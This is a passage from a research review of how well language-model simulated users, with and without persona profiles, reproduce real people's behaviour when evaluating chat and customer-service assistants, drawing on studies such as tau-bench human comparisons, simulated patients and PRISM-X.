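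Ten model configurations played these customers in conversations with five customer-service systems. The researchers measured adherence by using Kendall's tau to compare the order of the personas on each feature with the order the profiles specified. Tau is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated. With the second kind of profile, tau rose from 0.24 to 0.63 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.15 to 0.57 for GPT-5 mini. Six configurations improved clearly, but three from the Gemini family and one from Gemma barely changed.

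This measure favours the second kind of profile because it counts the features that the profile specifies. The researchers therefore added a measure that does not use those features. It compares short strings of characters to estimate how often two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. Chance is 0.5. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, rising from 0.57 to 0.67, so even its personas were only moderately distinguishable.

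Much of the improvement in distinctness came from the explicit rules. Without them in its profiles, GPT-5 mini lost about two-thirds of its gain on the second measure but only 30 per cent of its gain in tau. Stated rates alone seem to control the listed features fairly well without making the customer sound like a different person.

The simulated customers could also follow their profiles and still sound unnatural. Politeness often became a repeated "Thank you so much!", and hesitation became an "um" at the start of a sentence. A sociolinguist set the levels by hand, without records of real customers, so the results only show how well the simulated customers followed their profiles. To show how closely they resemble real people, someone would have to measure how often real anxious customers hedge and use those rates instead.

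Gemini did poorly here but ranked first in AgentPersonaBench. The two studies used different versions of Gemini, so the comparison is rough, but a model that reliably buys the right meal when simulating a vegan may still give that user the same writing style as every other. A developer should check that simulated users follow their profiles in the ways that matter for the test, which for a chat assistant include how they write.

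### Profiles drawn from real conversations

Zhu and colleagues take persona details from real users in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They had GPT-4o write up to 15 instructions for each of 7,275 users, with examples from the user's own messages. One instruction is to repeat words for emphasis, with the example "the most the most famous food". The example shows the simulator how far to take the habit, which should limit exaggeration.

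In a test of the profiles, GPT-4o was given the goal of a real conversation and played the user with and without the profile. GPT-4o also played the assistant and judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. With the profile, the average match rose from 24 to 45 per cent. One of the five, technical knowledge, was at 93 per cent with or without a profile, which raises both averages. For the other four, which cover personality, writing style, sharing of information and pacing, the average rose from 7 to 33 per cent. This is a large improvement, but GPT-4o still judged the users to be mismatched on these four about two-thirds of the time.

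The improvement may be smaller for conversations that were not used to build the profile. In 150 of the 600 test cases, the user had only one conversation, so the profile came from the conversation the simulator was trying to reproduce. The researchers removed the examples from these profiles but kept the instructions. In another 380 cases, they removed only the examples that came from the test conversation. Only the remaining 70 cases used a profile built entirely from other conversations. A separate result for those 70 would be the best estimate of how well the method works on a new conversation.

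Profiles of this kind describe English-language conversations of at least three turns with GPT-4o, so they can't show how someone who has never used a chatbot would write to one.

### Life stories and models without assistant training

Kang's doctoral dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (May 2026), argues that much of this work starts with the wrong kind of model. Almost all simulated users run on models that developers have trained to be helpful assistants. Before that training, a *base model* has only learned to continue text that many millions of people wrote. Kang regards the base model as a mixture of human voices and thinks that assistant training narrows it to a polite, cooperative one, so an assistant playing a rude customer gives an assistant's idea of rudeness. Kang calls the problems that researchers report "failures of the wrong default" and attributes them to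 this choice of model rather than to simulation or language models in general.

Kang compared the two kinds of model across seven model families and five collections of conversations. The base models better predicted what human users would write next, followed human patterns of dialogue more closely, and varied more in wording and meaning. This is direct evidence about how closely the models imitate people, because the comparison is with what people wrote.

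Kang gives a base model a persona through a life story, because base models don't follow instructions reliably and a list of attributes works poorly. The model writes first-person stories in response to an open-ended prompt such as "Tell me about yourself", and a matching procedure pairs each story with a real survey participant of similar demographics, such as age and education. The model then continues from the story, answering the survey as that participant. In three Pew Research Center surveys, the simulated answers were closer to the real distribution than those from earlier persona methods, including for under-represented groups.

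The method may be less representative than its results suggest. Kang's theoretical argument depends on the training text representing the people being simulated. People who rarely write online contribute little to that text, yet they are often the people developers add personas to cover. A model can't recover how they speak from a life story it wrote itself.

To test an assistant, a simulated user also needs abilities that answering surveys doesn't require. A simulated customer has to keep the same order number for the whole conversation, reveal it only when asked, and stop once the problem is solved. Kang suggests having a base model write several possible messages and an assistant-trained model choose one without rewriting it. Konnelly and colleagues had hoped to try UserLM-8B, a model trained to write as a user, but dropped it because it was too unstable. The instability of one small model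 doesn't refute Kang's argument, but it helps explain why most developers still use assistant-trained models.

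## Comparisons between simulated users and real people

The most direct way to check a claim about a population or subgroup is to give simulated users and real people the same tasks and the same assistant. Designers of detailed personas often postpone this comparison, and *PersonaEval* lists it as future work. Most of the large comparisons therefore use simulated users with no persona, or with profiles that leave out demographics.

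### One generic customer and nine groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, sorted the tasks into six levels by number of successes, and took three from each level, 18 in all. Each participant attempted four tasks, two from the harder levels and two from the easier ones.

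The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English (SAE) or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They fell into three age bands, while participants from the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Each of the nine groups had about 40 people, except AAVE speakers aged 55 or over, of whom the researchers found only 22.

They measured how well the simulated customer stood in for each group with a *calibration error*:

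calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the assistant's success rate with real people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the real conversations at that level. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. For example, the assistant succeeded with American participants in 30.8 per cent of attempts at the hardest level, where the simulated rate was 0, and in 39.0 per cent at the level where the simulated rate was 60. The errors are 30.8 and 21.0 points, which average 25.9. Comparing the average success rates instead would show a difference of only 4.9 points, between 34.9 per cent with real people and 30 per cent with simulated users.

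| Participants | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| SAE, 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| SAE, 35–54 | 52.2 | 11.3 |
| SAE, 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9 | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

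The 11-point gap between the two dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was 19 points among people aged 55 or over, although that figure is based on only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. Differences between countries were not statistically significant, but with only about 160 conversations per country, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 10 points.

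The study's main limitation is that the simulated customer had no identity. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality cues from the instructions given to both the people and the model, so that "Yusuf Rossi" became "User b63". They then compared all nine groups with the same six simulated success rates. The results are evidence against the idea that one generic simulated customer represents everyone equally well. They don't show whether a model told to play an older AAVE speaker would have matched real ones more closely.

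A group's calibration error partly reflects its success rate, because every group is compared with the same simulated results. The simulated success rate averages 50 per cent over the 18 tasks by construction, so a group that succeeds 39.4 per cent of the time must have an error of at least about 10 points.

A low success rate can result from users' mistakes rather than worse service from the assistant. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users, and decided who was responsible for each failure. With real people, they blamed the user in 62 per cent of cases and the assistant in 24 per cent. With simulated users, the figures were 40 per cent and 49 per cent. These figures combine all participants, so it isn't clear how much of the dialect gap came from the assistant and how much from participants who misread their instructions. The difference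 still matters to developers, because simulated failures would lead them to work on how the assistant carries out requests, while the real ones suggest that it should get better at noticing misunderstandings.

### How much of the calibration error is chance

Part of the calibration error is probably regression to the mean, caused by the way the researchers sorted the tasks, though this is an inference from the design and not something they report. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent in simulation will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33) and then count as a task with a simulated rate of 0. If the assistant also succeeds with 20 per cent of real people, the simulation appears to have underestimated its success, although the two true rates are identical. At the top of the scale, tasks that succeed in every run by chance make the simulation appear to overestimate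 it.

The effect could be large. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, tasks with no successes in five runs would have a true rate of 14 per cent on average, and tasks with five successes would average 86 per cent. The calibration error would then be nearly 9 points even if real customers succeeded exactly as often as simulated ones. The real spread is unknown, but the measured error for SAE speakers was only 11.7 points. Running the simulation again on the 18 chosen tasks, and using only the new results, would remove this problem.

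Regression to the mean can't explain everything. Under the same assumptions, it predicts a real rate of about 57 per cent at the level where American participants reached 39 per cent. It also can't explain the gap in success between dialects, because both groups faced the same tasks.

In a further experiment, Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to use words such as "please" and "thank you" sparingly, because simulated customers had been polite in 39 per cent of their messages and real ones in 20 per cent. The overall success rate changed little, from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent, but 11 of the 18 tasks moved to another difficulty level. They take this as evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. However, some of those tasks would have moved anyway, since a task with a true success rate of 50 per cent changes level in about three reruns out of four.

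### Changing only the simulator model

Changing the model that plays the customer can shift an assistant's measured success rate by nearly as much as the dialect gap among real people. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each of four simulators. The success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would measure a gain of about 9 points for the same assistant.

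It is hard to tell which figure is most accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be better at following the customer's instructions, or it may have seen τ-bench's tasks in training. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations, and they recommend reporting results from several simulators.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a March 2026 paper from Carnegie Mellon University, reports a broader comparison. In the study, 451 adults in the United States played the customers in all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. Three separate batches of participants each covered every task, so the team could also measure how closely people resemble one another. Thirty-one models then played the same customers.

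The team's similarity score averages six parts, each out of 100. The table compares the batches of people with the best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1.

| Part of the score | What it compares | People | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Message length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Uncertainty, questions, challenges | 88.0 | 74.5 |
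| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | 100 minus the calibration error | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | 100 minus the average error in survey answers about the assistant | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | | 92.7 | 76.0 |

For each behaviour in the first four parts, the score is twice the smaller of the two rates, divided by their sum and multiplied by 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and real people in 15.3 per cent, which gives 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100, or about 48. The method counts words and patterns, so it can count an ordinary "instead" as a reaction to an error.

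The largest shortfall is in style. Real customers often typed fragments, such as just a name and a ZIP code. Of their messages, 29 per cent were three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. In one return task, GPT-4o supplied everything the assistant needed and finished in three turns, while the real customer took eight.

For a developer who wants to predict success rates, the separate parts of the score are more useful than the total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3 overall because it wrote so little like a customer. But its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between batches of real people and lower than DeepSeek V3.1's 11.9. The comparison is rough, because each batch of people attempted each task only once and much of the 8.1 points is probably chance. Still, it suggests that a simulator can produce roughly the right success rate even if it doesn't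 write like a customer.

#### Inflated success or mixed errors

The assistant succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with real people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, at rates of up to 77.8 per cent. The team calls this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers volunteer what the assistant needs and stay cooperative when it makes mistakes. With four models trained to imitate users or play characters, the assistant succeeded less often than with real people. The team thinks these models followed the task instructions poorly, and their low similarity scores fit that explanation.

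In Seshadri and colleagues' study, simulated users underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The two studies conflict less than this difference suggests. In both, the average success rate was lower with real Americans than with simulated users, by about 5 points in Seshadri and colleagues' study. The underestimate came from tasks where the success rate with simulated users was 0. A rate of 0 can't be too high, and it will often be too low by chance. The Carnegie Mellon team defined a task's difficulty as its average success rate across all the simulators, so luck in a few runs affects its results much less. The two studies also used different assistants and tasks.

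Quality control may have narrowed the gap that the Carnegie Mellon team measured. The team kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the customer properly. A researcher labelled 51 conversations by hand and found 40 acceptable, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of those 40. Such a filter removes careless participants, but it may also remove people who were confused or gave up, and simulated users already fail to represent those kinds of customer.

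Participants' judgements of success also differed from those of τ-bench's automatic check. They thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check. In a third of those that passed, they said it had failed or only partly succeeded. A simulation could therefore predict the benchmark's success rate perfectly and still predict poorly how many customers would leave satisfied.

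#### A prompt for more human behaviour

On 50 of the tasks, the team gave GPT-5 mini a new prompt to make it behave more like a person, telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human rate of 11 per cent on those tasks. The share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human rate of 6. The similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. The test used one prompt on a small set of tasks, but it shows that a persona can make a simulated user less realistic overall even when each instruction describes something real people do.

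### Profiles taken from the conversations themselves

Profiles helped in an earlier study, *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), but those profiles were much richer than a list of demographic attributes. In that study, 107 paid workers held 909 conversations with nine assistants, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document, and rated each assistant out of 10. GPT-4o then played users with the same tasks, and a separate copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

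The researchers grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, into 27 groups for each kind of task. They then compared how simulated and real ratings ranked the groups. With a standard prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. With user profiles, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated tutoring conversation with a profile cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a real one.

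GPT-4o wrote each profile from the real conversation the simulation was meant to reproduce. The profile recorded what the student understood or what the writer wanted, and how the person wrote and interacted, none of which is included in a persona such as "retired nurse, 67". The improvement therefore shows that a detailed record of a conversation helps a model imitate that conversation.

Some profiles may also have included information about the assistant. A student described as struggling with fractions may have struggled because the tutor explained them badly. The simulated student would then struggle too, which would partly explain why the ratings agree. Basing each profile on a different conversation with the same person would avoid this.

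For tutoring, the best profiles described only interaction style, such as how often the student asked for clarification and how much feedback the student gave. Writing style alone made little difference. If this holds more widely, designers should put less effort into simulating typing errors and more into simulating what a user does after a confusing answer.

A high rank correlation supports a claim about which assistant is better, but not about how well either one serves people. A simulator that scored every assistant two points too high would still rank them correctly. In the real conversations, one person's result was also a weak predictor of another's. In 34 cases, two workers tried the same maths problem with the same tutor, and in 12 of those cases only one worker reached the right answer.

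### Simulated patients and medical advice

In a study of medical advice, simulated patients did not match real people, either in their average results or in which cases they found difficult. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, a sample that reflected the national population. Each read a scenario written by doctors, such as a sudden severe headache, then had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

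The researchers later replaced the participants with GPT-4o in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and assistant.

| Percentage correct | Assistant alone, given the full scenario | Simulated patients with an assistant | Real participants with an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of care | 56.3 | 57.3 | Below 44.2 |
| At least one relevant condition | 94.9 | 60.7 | Below 34.5 |

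In a sample of 30 conversations with real participants, 16 began with a message that left out important symptoms, and the person mentioned more later in only 7 of those. Many participants also failed to use what the assistant told them. The assistants named a relevant condition in 66 to 73 per cent of the real conversations, about twice as often as participants did in their final answers. τ-bench's automatic checks would miss a customer's failure to use the assistant's information unless it changed what the customer then asked for.

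The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people were divided. The simulated scores barely predicted the real ones. For the level of care, real participants scored only 2 or 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

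The lack of a relationship between simulated and real scores is a more serious problem than the inflated average. A developer can correct the average with a small human sample, but without that relationship, the correction can't identify which scenarios are dangerous.

Like Seshadri and colleagues, Bean and colleagues compared varied people with a generic simulated user. The prompt described GPT-4o only as a patient with no medical knowledge. Personas with different levels of education or anxiety might have produced more varied decisions, but the study can't show whether those decisions would have been the right ones. All three assistants date from 2024, so the human success rates may also be out of date.

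### Personas matched to real people

Seshadri and colleagues ran a small test of a demographic prompt that gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and hardly changed for Nigerians. Even the improvement for India is doubtful, because the simulated success rate rose from 50.0 to 55.6 per cent, further from the real rate of 46.2. The error could fall only because the researchers also sorted the tasks into new levels, which happened to match the Indian results better.

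A much larger study in May 2026 gave each simulated user the profile of a particular person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of the language model Llama side by side, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each of these people, with instructions that included the person's demographics, values and wishes for how an AI system should behave. It received the same conversation prompts, such as a request to discuss something controversial, and ranked the same four versions.

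Across the whole sample, simulated and real users ranked the four versions in the same order, and the strength of their preferences correlated at 0.98. Agreement was far worse for individuals, with the simulated user choosing the same favourite as the real person in 32.3 per cent of trials, when guessing would give 25 per cent. Even when GPT-4o read the person's real conversations and only had to rank the four versions, the figure was 40.1 per cent. By comparison, people's own rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite in 68.8 per cent of trials.

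One reason is that GPT-4o tended to prefer whichever version came first in its instructions. It ranked the first one best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the last one best in 7.2 per cent. The researchers shuffled the order each time, so this bias largely cancelled out in the average but added noise to each person's ranking. The correlation of 0.98 also comes from only four points. The result supports using matched personas to find which of a few assistants a varied group prefers, but not using them to work out what any one person wants.

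The simulated people also talked differently. Another model rated both groups on a scale from 1 to 10. The simulated people scored 3.6 for repeating their own profiles, compared with 1.4 for the real people, and 2.3 for naturalness, compared with 7.3. They often chose general policy topics such as universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion and immigration. They were much more like one another than the real participants were, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing. In response, the assistants became more opinionated and more sycophantic than they were with real people. A developer studying either trait would therefore have measured behaviour that the simulation partly caused.

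Kirk and colleagues come close to testing a subgroup claim, but they measure preference, and people can prefer an assistant that gives them worse advice. Every simulated user also had a profile, so the study can't show whether the profiles helped. The main results are for individuals and the whole sample, so they don't show whether simulated older people were closer to their real counterparts than simulated younger people were to theirs. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a smaller study of writing preferences, also used GPT-4o. It compared the model with 30 people and found that bias and a lack of depth kept the model from simulating them accurately.

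### People who play assigned roles

In many of these studies, the paid participants are also acting out a role. Someone told to return an air purifier can't decide that it isn't worth the trouble, and someone who reads about a severe headache doesn't feel the pain. Chen (2026) argues in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that comparisons with such participants can't test whether simulated users lose interest as real ones do.

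| Comparison | What the simulated user knew about the person | Where the real person's goal came from | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seshadri and colleagues | Nothing, in the main study | The researchers | Task success |
| *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* | Nothing | The benchmark | Behaviour, task success and ratings |
| Dou and colleagues | Knowledge, preferences and style | A list of problems or topics, or the person's own topic | Ratings of assistants |
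| Bean and colleagues | Nothing | The researchers | Medical decisions |
| Kirk and colleagues | Demographics, values and preferences | The person, within a broad theme | Preferred assistant |
| Chen | Demographics | The person | Next message |

Of these comparisons, only Seshadri and colleagues' small test with names and cities combines demographic personas with task success. A proper test of a subgroup claim would need both.

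Role-play could bias the human results in either direction. Real customers can walk away, which would lower the success rate. But they know their own orders and have money at stake, so they may make fewer of the mistakes that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on participants.

Chen avoided role-play by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales assistant and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Of the conversations, 793 ended in a payment. In a sample of 374 conversations, a Claude model received the customer's demographic profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, then wrote the customer's next message. Another model classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

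Real customers who didn't buy resisted the sale in 25.1 per cent of their messages, compared with 13.5 per cent for simulated customers who didn't buy. The real customers seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9 per cent of their messages, compared with 40.1 per cent for the simulated ones. In one case, the real parent replied that they were busy, while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. A company that tested sales tactics on simulated customers like these would probably overestimate how well pressure works.

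Chen also concludes that telling the simulator it may lose interest doesn't solve the problem. On a scale from 0 to 4, the original simulator overstated interest by 0.40 among people who didn't buy and by 0.09 among those who did. After the instruction, the errors were 0.10 and −0.19, so the gap between the groups had barely changed. But the simulator has no information about who will eventually buy, whereas a real customer's next message often contains a hint. Even a perfect simulator would therefore slightly overstate interest among people who later refused and slightly understate it among those who later bought, which is the pattern that remained. The average error, which is less affected by this, fell from 0.24 to −0.04, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen suggests.

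*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also starts from real conversations, about 1,000 of them, between people and chatbots in 16 domains. Simulated users again struggled to reproduce the friction that real people bring to a conversation, and their success varied by domain. A simulator checked against real shoppers may therefore still imitate patients or students poorly.
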